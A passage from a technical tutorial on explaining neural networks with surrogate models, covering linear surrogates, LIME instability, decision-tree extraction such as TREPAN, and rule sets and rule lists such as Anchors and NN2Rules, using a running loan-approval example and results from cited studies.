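where each input is 1 if true and 0 if false. With a cut-off of 0.5, this formula gives the right decision in all four cases. But an applicant who reads it will conclude that a large debt raises the risk even with a stable job, which is false. The result is worse when one input reverses the effect of another. If the network gives a risk of 1 to people with exactly one of the two problems, both of the best weights are zero, and the explanation leaves out the only two facts that matter.

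One remedy is to add an input for the combination, such as "large debt and unstable job". Twenty inputs have 190 possible pairs, so it helps to have some idea which pairs to try. A local explanation is only a partial remedy. It may correctly give weight to the unstable job for an applicant with a large debt, but it won't show that this weight depends on the debt.

### Correlated inputs

Income and credit limit tend to rise together, so a surrogate can often use either one in place of the other. Zou and Hastie (2005) showed in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* that the lasso tends to keep one input from a highly correlated group, and that the choice is arbitrary. If two identical inputs need a total weight of 4, then weights of 4 and 0, 0 and 4, or 1 and 3 fit equally well and incur the same penalty. Refitting the surrogate on a fresh sample of applications can therefore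 change the explanation of the same network, so one applicant might be told that income was decisive and another that the credit limit was.

Zou and Hastie's method, the elastic net, adds a penalty on the squares of the weights. Identical inputs then receive identical weights, and strongly correlated inputs tend to enter or leave the model together. But in a short explanation, near-duplicates take up several of the few places. Merging them into one readable input, such as "income and credit limit", may be better.

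Someone explaining a network can also run it on made-up cases where the two inputs disagree, which a statistician with fixed records cannot do. LIME does this by default because it draws each input independently. The results can show which input the network uses. However, some of the artificial applicants will have a tiny income and an enormous credit limit, and the training data may have included no one like that. The network's outputs for them may therefore reveal little about its outputs for real people.

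### Units and rare facts

The weight of debt in the hand-worked formula is −0.5 per thousand dollars. If debt were measured in single dollars, the weight would be −0.0005, and a reader who ranked the inputs by weight would think debt hardly mattered. Showing contributions, as in the table, avoids this problem.

An input's units also affect whether the lasso keeps it, because the lasso penalises large weights and changing the units changes the size of the weight. Step 3 therefore puts the inputs on a common scale, but there are several ways to choose one. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, found that this choice can change both which inputs the lasso keeps and their weights.

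The penalty is especially likely to remove rare yes-or-no facts from the explanation. If a fact is coded as 0 or 1 and is true for a share q of applicants, the quantity that has to exceed the penalty is proportional to q(1 − q). This is 0.25 for a fact true of half the applicants, but about 0.02 for a past bankruptcy, which is true of 2%. The bankruptcy therefore needs nearly thirteen times as large an effect to stay in the explanation. Dividing each fact's coded value by its standard deviation reduces that ratio to about 3.6. Dividing by q(1 − q) removes the bias, but Larsson and Wallin show that it makes the estimated weight much noisier. A lender that cares about bankruptcies could instead build a separate explanation for applicants who have had one.

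### Small weights that add up

The seventeen facts missing from the lender's formula may each have had a small effect. If ten of them would each have added 0.3 to the applicant's score, together they would have added 3, enough to turn a score of −2 into an approval. Small effects often cancel out across a whole population, but may not within a particular group. Young applicants tend to have short credit histories, few accounts and little in savings together, so leaving out these facts can shift their scores in the same direction.

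The lender can check for this by comparing the surrogate's score with the network's output for each applicant, on the same scale, and showing the difference as an extra line labelled "everything else". If that line is larger than the others, the short list doesn't adequately explain that decision.

### Explanations that change between runs

*Green LIME* (2025) calls instability the most frequent criticism of LIME. LIME generates its artificial cases at random, so two runs on the same applicant can give different weights. *S-LIME* (2021), which is a different paper from Gaudel's similarly titled one, measured this by running LIME 100 times on a single case from breast cancer data. Each run used 1,000 artificial cases and kept the five most important inputs. Only three inputs appeared consistently, and their order varied.

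Larger samples reduce this kind of variation. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the weights settle at fixed values as the sample grows, though a narrow neighbourhood can require an impractically large sample. More sampling doesn't remove the effect of choices made beforehand, such as what LIME puts in place of the patches it removes from an image. *GLIME* (2023) compared six replacements, including black, white and the patch's average colour, and found that the choice changed which patches ranked as most influential, even with more than 2,000 samples. Repeating the explanation with a new random sample is a necessary check, but a stable result may still depend on an arbitrary setting.

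### What a faithful surrogate can leave out

Even a stable linear surrogate that matches the network closely may omit whatever made the network worth using. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measures the match with a linearity score:

linearity score = 1 − (average of (f(x) − g(x))²) / (variance of f(x))

where f is the network and g is the linear surrogate that fits it best. This is the usual R², the share of variation that a model accounts for, with the network's outputs in place of the true answers. A score of 1 means that a weighted sum reproduces the network exactly. In a test on an artificial wavy curve, a network learned the curve almost perfectly and its linearity score was −0.01, so a linear explanation of it would have been worthless.

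On a dataset of medical insurance costs, a small network had a linearity score of 0.92. Eshbaugh also compared three models with the true costs:

| Model | R² against the true costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model fitted directly to the costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate fitted to the network | 0.67 |

The network beat the ordinary linear model by 0.09 because it used patterns that no weighted sum, and therefore no linear surrogate, can express. Those patterns were in the small part of the network's behaviour that the surrogate missed, so someone reading the surrogate's weights would learn most of what the network does but not why it beat the simpler model.

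It is harder to explain why the surrogate does so much worse than the ordinary linear model. If both were least-squares fits tested on the same people, the difference could come only from errors in the network that follow a roughly linear pattern, such as predicting costs that are too high for every smoker. Eshbaugh doesn't examine the network's errors, and the gap may be partly due to the details of training.

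In a second test, on California house prices, Eshbaugh trained a network on the middle 80% of the income range and then tested it on the extremes. In the middle, the network's typical error was 0.52 and the surrogate's was 0.72. In the top tenth, the network's error rose to 0.93, above the surrogate's 0.84, but the linearity score was still about 0.65. The score therefore did not reflect the network's lower reliability at high incomes. A good score in the middle also did not guarantee one in the bottom tenth, where it fell to 0.29.

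Fitting an ordinary linear model to the true outcomes takes little extra work and gives the lender a baseline for the network. If the linear model predicts repayment almost as well as the network, the lender could use it to make the decisions instead, and its weights would then describe exactly how those decisions are made.

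## Building a decision tree explanation

A decision tree can represent relationships that a weighted sum can't, such as a large debt mattering only for applicants with an unstable job. To extract a tree from a trained network, one runs the network on many inputs, records the outputs, and looks for tests that divide the inputs into groups with the same output.

The tree learns from the network's outputs rather than from the true outcomes. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026), which fits a shallow tree to a network for graph data, treats every disagreement between the tree and the network as a fault of the tree. Training data is also easier to find, because the network supplies the outputs the tree learns from. The lender doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid, but it can still use their applications and add artificial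 ones.

### Choosing a test

Most algorithms choose one test at a time and prefer the test that leaves the purest groups. A common measure is the Gini impurity, which for the lender is

impurity = 1 − (share approved)² − (share refused)²

A group's impurity is 0 when the network gives everyone in the group the same decision, and 0.5 when the network approves half of them. A test splits a group in two, and the test's impurity reduction is the original group's impurity minus the average impurity of the two new groups, weighted by their sizes.

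Suppose the network approves six of ten applicants and refuses four. The impurity is 1 − 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.48. The table compares two possible first tests.

| Test | Applicants who meet it | Applicants who don't | Average impurity afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two missed payments | 3 refused | 6 approved, 1 refused | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.245 = 0.171 | 0.309 |
| Less than a year in the job | 2 refused | 6 approved, 2 refused | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.300 | 0.180 |

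The test on missed payments scores best, so the algorithm puts it at the top of the tree. The algorithm then repeats the search among the seven applicants with at most two missed payments. If the one refused applicant among them is also the only one with less than a year in the job, a second test, on time in the job, separates that applicant from the rest, which gives the lender's tree of depth 2. For a numerical output, such as a probability or the activation of a unit, the algorithm uses variance instead of Gini impurity.

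The algorithm tries every possible threshold for an input, so an input with many thresholds, such as income, has more chances to produce a large reduction by luck. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Random Forests* that CART, the standard tree algorithm, can therefore favour these inputs. An alternative called CTree first picks the input with a statistical test, then looks for a threshold.

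Choosing one test at a time can also miss a useful combination of tests. A tree of depth 2 can exactly represent the network that gives a risk of 1 to people with exactly one of two problems, for which both of the best linear weights were zero. But if the four combinations of problems are equally common, neither test reduces the impurity by itself, because half of each resulting group has a risk of 1. An algorithm that stops when no single test reduces the impurity won't find this tree.

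### TREPAN and the shortage of examples at deep nodes

Each test splits the cases, so later tests are chosen using fewer of them. If 1,000 applications split evenly every time, a test at the fourth level is chosen using about 125 applications and one at the seventh using about 16. With only 16, the chosen threshold may fit those applicants by chance.

Someone explaining a network can make up new applications and run the network on them, while someone learning from repayment records has to wait for more records. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, built an algorithm called TREPAN on this idea. In their experiments, TREPAN used at least 1,000 cases to choose each test. With 125 real applications at a node, it would generate 875 more, all satisfying the tests above that node, such as "at most two missed payments".

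TREPAN differs from ordinary tree algorithms in three other ways. It decides where to grow next with the score

reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of cases that arrive at a node and fidelity is the tree's current fidelity on those cases. A node that receives 40% of applicants with 90% fidelity scores 0.04, and one that receives 10% with 50% fidelity scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands the smaller group first. It also allows tests of the form "at least two of these three conditions hold". Finally, it keeps querying the network at a node until it can either split the node or conclude, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of the cases there get the same output. In the second case the node becomes a leaf.

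Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on networks with one hidden layer of at most 40 units, and limited the trees to 15 tests. The table gives percentages on cases not used for fitting. C4.5, an ordinary tree algorithm, learned directly from the true answers.

| Data | Network's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 81.8 | 71.0 | 94.1 |
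| DNA promoters | 90.6 | 87.6 | 84.4 | 85.7 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 91.4 | 90.3 | 92.4 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2 | 90.8 | 89.2 | 95.9 |

The trees that learned from the network were more accurate than those that learned from the true answers, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. Eshbaugh found the reverse with linear surrogates. The extra examples are a plausible reason for the trees' higher accuracy. The "at least two of three" tests can't be the whole reason, because an algorithm that used such tests without querying a network also did worse than TREPAN on all four data sets.

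Those tests make the trees look smaller than they are. On the protein data, the TREPAN tree had 10 tests and the C4.5 tree had 155, but TREPAN's 10 tests contained 36 conditions in total.

TREPAN draws each input separately from its distribution in the training data, so, like LIME, it can create improbable applicants. A threshold deep in the tree may then depend on the network's outputs for people who don't exist. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, reduce this problem by describing the training data as a mixture of clusters and sampling new cases from those. They compared their trees with CART trees on five data sets where the model being explained was a neural network. Their trees had higher fidelity on all five, but the gain was often small. On a scale where 1 is perfect, fidelity was 0.956 against 0.949 for breast cancer and 0.997 against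 0.964 for skin diseases.

### Stopping, pruning and measuring fidelity

A tree that keeps growing will eventually match the network on every case it was fitted to, and so will also fit accidental patterns in those cases. A maximum depth or a minimum number of cases per leaf can be set to stop the growth early. Alternatively, the tree can be grown fully and then pruned by removing branches that don't improve fidelity on a separate set of cases. Pruning takes longer, but it can keep a test that is useful only in combination with the next one.

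The final measurement of fidelity needs a third set of cases, not used to grow or prune the tree. For the lender these should be real applications, because a tree that matches the model on unrealistic applicants may still disagree with it on real ones. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) describes TREPAC, a successor to TREPAN for classifiers built on language models. TREPAC calculates how many examples to query so that the tree's rate of disagreement with the model is very probably below a chosen limit. This guarantee holds only for inputs from the same source as the queried examples.

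### What a tree makes visible

Every applicant follows exactly one path through a tree to one leaf. Separate rules may overlap or leave some applicants uncovered, unless their designer prevents it. An applicant's path through the tree also serves as a local explanation, since it is a conjunction of the conditions the applicant met.

The thresholds are explicit, although they may not be exactly where the network's output changes.

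A tree also shows interactions between features. For the network that reacts to a large debt only when the job is unstable, the tree tests the job first. A stable job leads to "low risk", and the test on debt appears only on the other branch, so a reader can see that debt does not affect the prediction for someone with a stable job.

Trees are poor at describing gradual influence, because every case in a leaf gets the same prediction. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) compared local surrogates on a diabetes data set. A linear surrogate reproduced 88.6% of the variation in the model's outputs, while an ordinary decision tree reproduced 56.2%.

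### Repeated branches

A tree can also be much longer than the pattern it describes, because it may have to repeat the same tests on several branches.

Suppose the lender's network approves anyone with at most two missed payments and at least a year in the job, and also anyone with a guarantor and an income above 30,000. As rules, this takes two statements and a default:

- IF missed payments are at most two AND years in the job are at least one, THEN approve.
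- IF there is a guarantor AND income is above 30,000, THEN approve.
- Otherwise, refuse.

A decision tree has to start with the same test for every applicant. If it starts with missed payments, applicants can fail the first rule in two places, by having too many missed payments or too little time in the job, and each place needs its own copy of the tests on the guarantor and the income. The tree ends up with six tests and seven leaves, and a reader has to notice that two of its branches are identical. A third rule for approval would need its tests copied into every place where an applicant can fail the first two.

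### The size of the tree and the length of a path

A complete tree of depth 6 has 63 tests and 64 leaves, but an applicant who wants to understand one decision reads only six tests. An auditor who wants to know everything the network might do has to read all 63. The lender should therefore limit the depth if it shows people single paths, and the number of leaves if it shows them the whole tree.

Paths in the same tree can have different lengths. If 30% of applicants have more than two missed payments, then 30% reach a leaf of the lender's original tree after one test and 70% after two, so the average path has 1.7 tests. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) measures a tree's size by this average. Its method adds a penalty to the network's training so that a tree with short paths can approximate the trained network.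 The trees extracted from such networks had a fidelity of at least 0.90 in all but one case. The method is an option only when the network can be retrained.

A path can often be written with fewer conditions than it has tests. If one test is "debt above 5,000" and a later one is "debt at most 15,000", the lender can print a single condition, "debt between 5,000 and 15,000".

### When nobody reads the tree

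Sometimes the size of the tree doesn't need a limit. *LIMETREE* (2025) describes a local method that works like LIME but fits a tree instead of a weighted sum. For a photograph, each test checks whether a certain patch of the image is visible, and each leaf gives the probabilities of several labels at once, such as "tabby cat" and "golden retriever".

An earlier version of the same work, *LIMEtree* (2020), distinguishes between the kinds of explanation a tree can provide. A program can use the tree to answer "what if" questions, find changes that would alter the output, pick out typical examples, or rank the patches by importance. The user then sees only a short answer, so the tree can be as large as fidelity requires. The limit on tree size matters when the user sees the tree itself or the rules along its paths.

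Ten patches, each visible or hidden, give 1,024 combinations. A tree with one leaf for each combination reproduces the network's output on all of them exactly. Such a tree is a table of the network's outputs, and running the network would answer a single "what if" question just as well. For the lender, even a tree with a leaf for every combination may not be exact, because LIME's bins for tabular data group many different people into one combination, and the network may give them different outputs.

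*LIMETREE* also reports that its trees were more faithful than LIME at two-thirds of the complexity, but this comparison favours the trees because it measures a tree's complexity by its depth and LIME's by its number of weights. With nine patches, two-thirds of the complexity means a depth of 6, and a tree of that depth can have 64 leaves, while LIME has nine weights.

In a pilot study, eight people used both kinds of explanation to say how the presence of one object in a picture affects the network's confidence about another. They got 25% more of the questions right with the tree, but all eight found the tree difficult or very difficult to read and LIME easy or very easy to use. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the result is consistent with the driving experiment, in which people also did well with trees they disliked.

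### Good average fidelity and a poor leaf

The lender's tree had a fidelity of 93% on 1,000 applications. The leaves could look like this:

| Leaf | Applications | Agreements with the network | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 582 | 97% |
| B | 300 | 288 | 96% |
| C | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 930 | 93% |

The tree disagrees with the network on four in ten applicants in leaf C. An applicant can't tell this from the tree, because the path to leaf C looks as definite as the others. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for reasoning about trees, treats the fidelity at a leaf as the confidence in that leaf's prediction. It takes very little effort to print that figure next to each leaf.

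Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek (2024), in *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations*, propose judging a tree by the accuracy of its worst leaf. Their trees predict true outcomes rather than a network's outputs, but the same calculation works for fidelity. In one example, they use data from COMPAS, a system that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A leaf in their tree predicts that defendants under 23 with up to three earlier offences will reoffend within two years, but on new cases, 40% of the defendants in that leaf did not.

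On another data set, an ordinary tree had a leaf with an accuracy of only 57.1%. Nemecek and colleagues fitted a second tree to make the worst leaf as accurate as possible. Its overall accuracy was similar, and its worst leaf reached 86.5%. On the COMPAS data, though, their tree's overall accuracy was below 65%, slightly lower than that of an ordinary tree of the same depth. That loss seems acceptable when each person will read only their own path.

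A small leaf may contain too few real applications to measure its fidelity well. The lender can generate more applications that satisfy the leaf's conditions and run the network on them, though some may be unrealistic.

### Trees that change with the sample

Trees are notoriously unstable. In *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023) fitted one tree to half of the records in a study of patients with sarcoma, a type of cancer, and then another to all of them. The first tree had a depth of 4 and used five inputs, while the second had a depth of 2 and used two, so a doctor who had learned the first tree would have had to learn a new one.

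This happens because many different trees can fit the same data almost equally well, so a few new cases can change which one fits best. A change near the top then alters everything below it. Bertsimas and Digalakis fit many trees to random resamples of the data, measure how far each tree is from the others, and choose one that is accurate and close to the rest. Across six medical data sets, the most stable of the good trees were 38% closer to the others than the most accurate ones were. They also had 22% fewer nodes, but their accuracy score was 0.76 instead of 0.80, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

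Those trees learned from a fixed set of patients. When a tree explains a model, new examples are easy to generate, and Bastani and colleagues tested how much they help. They extracted ten trees from the same model of diabetes risk and counted how often two trees had the same input and threshold at the same node. With 2,000 new samples for each node, 52% of the nodes matched, and with 20,000 samples 67% did. With an older method, which has trouble generating cases for deep nodes, only 22% and 25% matched. Extra samples therefore make a tree considerably more stable, but a third of the nodes still differed with 20,000 samples. The lender could benefit from extracting several trees and relying mainly on the tests that recur across them.

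### A recent comparison on random forests

Mairhöfer and colleagues ran the broadest recent test of these methods, comparing 12 ways of building surrogates or extracting rules on 67 real data sets and 11 simulated ones. The models they explained were random forests, so their rankings may not apply to the lender's neural network.

For models that output a label, the inTrees method matched the forests' predictions best on average. It extracts rules from the trees inside a forest, and a neural network has no such trees. CTree and an ordinary CART tree came next. Both need only the model's predictions, so the lender could use either.

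For models that output a number, SLIM gave the best match on 23 of 28 data sets. It builds a tree and puts a weighted sum in each leaf, so it can represent both gradual influence and interactions. But the reader has to understand a separate set of weights for every leaf, and a count of the tests in the tree leaves out that effort. Mairhöfer and colleagues advise using a single linear model when it does about as well.

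They also found that the surrogates often relied on different inputs from the forests. In a simulation where the answer depended on exactly one of two conditions being true, the method that best matched the forest's predictions used a rather different set of inputs. Likewise, a tree extracted from the lender's network could split first on credit limit when the network actually relies on income. As long as credit limit and income rise and fall together, the tree can have high fidelity despite this mistake.

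## Building decision rules

Separate rules avoid the repeated branches of a tree, but they can conflict and may not cover every applicant. Anyone building rules therefore has to decide how many conditions each rule should have and how to resolve conflicts.

### Precision and coverage

A rule's coverage is the share of all cases that satisfy its conditions. Its precision is its fidelity on those cases, meaning the share of them for which the network gives the output that the rule predicts.

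Suppose the lender builds an approval rule one condition at a time and checks it on 1,000 applications, of which the network approves 634.

| Conditions so far | Covered | Approved by the network | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 634 | 63% | 100% |
| Missed payments at most two | 700 | 622 | 89% | 70% |
| AND at least a year in the job | 600 | 582 | 97% | 60% |
| AND income above 30,000 | 400 | 396 | 99% | 40% |
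| AND debt above 5,000 | 250 | 246 | 98% | 25% |

Adding a condition cannot raise coverage, because everyone who meets four conditions also meets the first three. Precision usually rises, because people and algorithms pick conditions to raise it, but it can fall. The condition on debt excludes 150 applicants, all of whom the network approves, so precision falls slightly.

When to stop adding conditions depends on how serious a wrong prediction would be. The condition on income removes 14 of the rule's 18 errors but leaves 200 more applicants without a rule.

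### Rule sets and rule lists

In an unordered rule set, each rule holds regardless of the others, so a reader can start anywhere. The set needs a default output for cases that no rule covers and a way to settle conflicts between rules. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, use the most common output as the default. When rules conflict, they follow the one with the best F1 score, which combines precision with the share of an output's cases that the rule captures. On their three data sets, between 14% and 22% of cases needed the default or the tie-break, so the lender should print the default and the tie-break next to the rules. Otherwise, readers cannot work out the output for many applicants.

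An ordered rule list has no conflicts, because the first rule that applies decides the case:

1. IF missed payments are more than two, THEN refuse.
2. ELSE IF years in the job are less than one AND debt is above 10,000, THEN refuse.
3. ELSE IF income is above 30,000, THEN approve.
4. ELSE refuse.

The third rule lists one condition, but it applies only if the first two rules do not. Written out in full, it is "IF missed payments are at most two AND (years in the job are at least one OR debt is at most 10,000) AND income is above 30,000, THEN approve". This has four conditions and is no longer a simple conjunction, because a rule with two conditions fails to apply if either condition is false. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore include the conditions of all earlier rules when they measure the length of a rule in a list.

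They also tested a set and a list that predicted diseases from patients' records on 47 students from a data mining course. Students with the set answered 97% of true-or-false questions correctly, compared with 82% for students with the list. When students had to describe in words which patients the model would diagnose with a disease, they got 81% of descriptions right with the set and 17% with the list. Different algorithms had produced the set and the list, so the order of the rules may not explain the whole gap. But students with the list often forgot that a rule applies only if the earlier rules fail, a mistake that isn't possible with a set.

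The order matters less if every rule in a list predicts the same output. *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models* (Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans, 2018) uses a separate rule list for each topic to explain a network that sorts newsgroup posts into four topics. In the "electronics" list, the fourteenth rule has the single condition that the word "voltage" counts towards the topic. Its length is 39 by Lakkaraju and colleagues' measure, but a reader can interpret it without checking the earlier rules, because any of them that applied would also have predicted "electronics". The order affects only the counts printed beside the rule, which show that it was right for all eight posts that reached it. However, a post can satisfy the lists for two topics, so predictions can conflict again.

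### Growing one local rule

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, explain a single decision with a rule that is nearly sufficient for it. As long as the rule's conditions hold, changing the other inputs almost never changes the output. For a case x and a rule A that x satisfies, the requirement is

precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A) ≥ 0.95

where f is the network and z is a randomly altered copy of x. For the lender, the simplest version of the procedure has five steps:

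1. Start with a rule that has no conditions.
2. Make a candidate rule from each remaining fact about the applicant by adding that fact as a condition.
3. Generate altered applicants who satisfy each candidate, run the network on them, and count how often the output stays the same.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest estimated precision.
5. Stop if its precision is at least 95% with enough confidence. Otherwise, return to step 2.

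Reaching enough confidence can require many samples. If the output stays the same for 97 of 100 altered applicants, the rule has not yet passed, because a rule with a true precision of 94% would do at least that well about one time in seven. If the output stays the same for 970 of 1,000, chance is no longer a plausible explanation. To reduce the number of samples needed, the algorithm concentrates its sampling on the leading candidate rule and its closest rival.

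For tabular data, an altered applicant keeps the inputs named in the rule and takes all the others from one real record. The inputs from that record are therefore consistent with each other, which may not be true in LIME's artificial cases, but they may be inconsistent with the inputs the rule holds fixed.

The simple version can't undo a poor early choice, and it ignores coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore keep ten candidates at each step and return the rule with the largest coverage among those that pass. They can discard any candidate with lower coverage than the best rule so far, because adding conditions can't increase coverage.

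One example comes from an online lender. For a large collection of decision trees, the rule "IF the credit score is at most 649, THEN bad loan" needed no other condition. The rule for a good loan required both a credit score between 649 and 699 and a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000.

Such rules can be precise but narrow. Ribeiro and colleagues explained small networks with two layers of 50 units. The table shows how well, on average, a rule found for one case worked on new cases.

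| Data | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Income of US adults (the "Adult" data) | 95.6% | 7.6% |
| Rearrest after prison | 93.4% | 1.1% |
| Online loans | 96.7% | 16.6% |

On the rearrest data, a rule that explains one person's prediction applies to about one in ninety other people. Showing several rules helps if they cover different people. For a collection of trees on the same data, ten well-chosen rules covered about half of all cases, while a single rule covered 4.8% on average.

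Because a rule is narrow, readers can tell when it doesn't apply. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict a model's outputs after seeing either rules or LIME's weights, and allowed them to answer "I don't know". On the Adult data, students who had seen one rule answered 43% of the questions, all correctly. Students who had seen one LIME explanation answered 89% and got 68% of those right, which is about 61 right and 28 wrong out of every 100 questions. Which is better depends on how much worse a wrong prediction is than no prediction. The rule's advantage on these data disappeared after a second explanation, when both groups got about 8 in 100 wrong and the LIME group got more right. On the rearrest data, the students with rules still made far fewer errors after two explanations.

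A rule becomes long when the case is close to the model's decision boundary. For one man in the Adult data, the model gave a 57% probability of a high income, and the rule needed nine conditions, including his age, race and occupation. A reader learns little from this rule except that almost any change could alter the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME's weights may be more useful for such cases.

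The Alan Turing Institute points out that the method has to divide numerical inputs into ranges, which can create arbitrary thresholds, and that it may find no suitable rule if the required precision is too high.

A sufficient rule also doesn't give the applicant a way to change the decision. An applicant who reads "IF missed payments are more than two, THEN refuse" can infer that a higher income is unlikely to help, but can't infer that fewer missed payments would lead to approval, because the network might then refuse for another reason.

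### Choosing a global set

A global explanation needs rules that work well together, so Lakkaraju and colleagues choose the whole set at once. They first list every conjunction that at least 1% of the cases satisfy. They then look for the combination of these candidates with the highest score. Leaving out constants, the score is

score = − λ₁ × (number of rules) − λ₂ × (total conditions) − λ₃ × (overlap between rules with the same output) − λ₄ × (overlap between rules with different outputs) + λ₅ × (outputs that have a rule) − λ₆ × (cases covered wrongly) + λ₇ × (cases covered correctly by at least one rule)

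where the λ's are weights that set the importance of each term. Overlap is the number of cases that two rules share.

Suppose the lender already has the rule on missed payments and time in the job, and considers adding "IF there is a guarantor AND income is above 30,000, THEN approve". The new rule covers 84 applicants. The network approves 80 of them, including 50 the first rule already covers, and refuses the other 4. Suppose also that the score gains 1 point for each newly covered correct applicant, and loses 1 for each wrongly covered applicant, 10 for each rule, 5 for each condition and 0.1 for each shared applicant. Adding the rule then changes the score by 30 − 4 − 10 − 10 − 5 = 1, so the lender should add it. If the rule needed a third condition to cover the same people, the change would be −4, and the lender should leave it out.

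With 100 candidate rules there are about 10³⁰ possible sets, too many to try, so the algorithm adds and removes rules according to their estimated effect on the score. Lakkaraju and colleagues prove that its expected score is at least about two-fifths of the best possible. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the score includes large constants added to keep every term positive. With many choices of weights, a set containing no rules would meet it. The search is also slow, although *PyIDS*, by Filip and Kliegr, describes a version that can be several orders of magnitude faster.

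To measure how short rules affect accuracy, Lakkaraju and colleagues removed the two terms for the number of rules and conditions. On records of about 150,000 patients, covering six diseases, the average rule grew from 3.2 conditions to 6.9, and the number of rules from 12 to 14. The accuracy score rose from 0.612 to 0.636, where guessing scores 0.5. The shorter rules were slightly less accurate, though neither set was very accurate. Removing the term that counts outputs with a rule left one rare blood cancer without any rule. A lender whose network sometimes outputs "refer to a specialist" could likewise lose the rule for that output.

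These rule sets predicted true diagnoses and outcomes. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) adapts the method to explain a network's outputs.

### The price of an exact set

A set of rules can reproduce a network exactly if the set can be as large as needed. *NN2Rules* works through the network layer by layer. For each unit, it finds the conjunctions under which the activation is always zero and those under which it equals a particular weighted sum of the inputs. It then combines these conjunctions to describe the units in the next layer.

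A small example in the paper is a network that judges whether a tomato is ripe. In simplified form, its two hidden units are

unit 1 = max(0, 3 × red + large − 3)

unit 2 = max(0, red + large − 1)

where "red" and "large" are each 1 if true and 0 if false, and the network answers "ripe" when the two activations add up to at least 1. If the tomato isn't red, both activations are zero whatever its size. If it is red but not large, both are again zero, and if it is red and large, both are 1. The entire network is therefore equivalent to "IF red AND large, THEN ripe", with "not ripe" as the default.

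Real data rarely lead to such a short answer. On the Adult data, *NN2Rules* used a network with only nine hidden units, in layers of six and three, to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Reproducing the network took 12,802 rules, about seven times as many as it would take to list every distinct high earner in the training data, because the rules also cover combinations of characteristics that nobody in the data had. Some of the length comes from the method, which considers the inputs in a fixed order and can split one rule into several longer ones.

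*NN2Rules* also tested a shorter version that keeps only the supported rules, meaning those that at least one training case satisfies. The last two columns give the shorter version's fidelity on all new cases and on the new cases that the network got wrong.

| Data | All rules | Supported rules | Fidelity of supported rules | Fidelity on the network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
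| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admissions | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Car ratings | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

Dropping 96% of the rules reduced fidelity by less than one percentage point on the Adult data. On the nursery data, dropping only 38 rules made little difference to overall fidelity, but the remaining rules matched barely half of the network's errors. An engineer looking for the cause of those errors would need the dropped rules.

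Even 553 rules are too many to read in one sitting. The first few rules with the highest coverage account for most of the fidelity, so one could keep only those, but people with unusual circumstances would then get the default prediction. Some newer methods limit the size from the start. *Bern2Edge* (2026), which prepares networks to run on small devices, extracts short conjunctions from the Adult data with what it describes as a modest loss of accuracy.

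### Grouping the inputs

The number of rules also grows when each input is relevant to very few cases. A model that predicts a person's gender from the Facebook pages they like may use thousands of pages, and a rule about any one page covers hardly anyone. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021), in *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, group such inputs into broader ones called metafeatures. An algorithm finds pages that tend to attract the same people and assigns each page to one group. Each group's metafeature is the share of a person's likes that fall in that group, so a rule might begin "IF more than 10% of likes are for pages about football".

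They fitted trees with at most 32 leaves to models trained on nine data sets. Each tree gave at most 32 rules, with up to five conditions per rule. Grouping raised fidelity on eight of the nine data sets, and the average gain across all nine was 6 percentage points. Fidelity rose from 75% to 82% on the Facebook data, and from 63% to 84% on a data set about the popularity of photographs on Flickr. Without grouping, the Flickr rules were almost worthless, because always predicting the model's more common output would also have matched it about 63% of the time.

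These tests used logistic regressions with thousands of weights, not neural networks. Grouping should help with a network trained on similar data, because the problem comes from the inputs, but these tests don't show that it does.

Grouping inputs hides detail from the explainee. A rule about football pages can't show that the model relied on one particular club. The groups may also lack a clear meaning, and Ramon and colleagues assumed, but did not test, that people would understand them. Categories made by experts are easier to name, but they gave lower fidelity than the automatic groups on both data sets where they were available, and lower fidelity than the original inputs on one of them. Grouping also doesn't reliably make the rules more stable. When Ramon and colleagues refitted the rules to resampled data, grouping raised the overlap in the inputs the rules used from 9% to 75% for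 one set of film viewers, with only ten groups, but lowered it from 33% to 18% for tweets about airlines, with 700 groups.

### Training a sparser network

Photographs present a harder problem, because a condition on a single pixel means nothing to a reader. Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020), in *ERIC*, instead build rules from the channels of an image network, which this literature calls filters or kernels. NeSyFOLD, a later framework, does the same with the channels of the final convolutional layer, the last one to repeat its calculation across the image. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe how it works:

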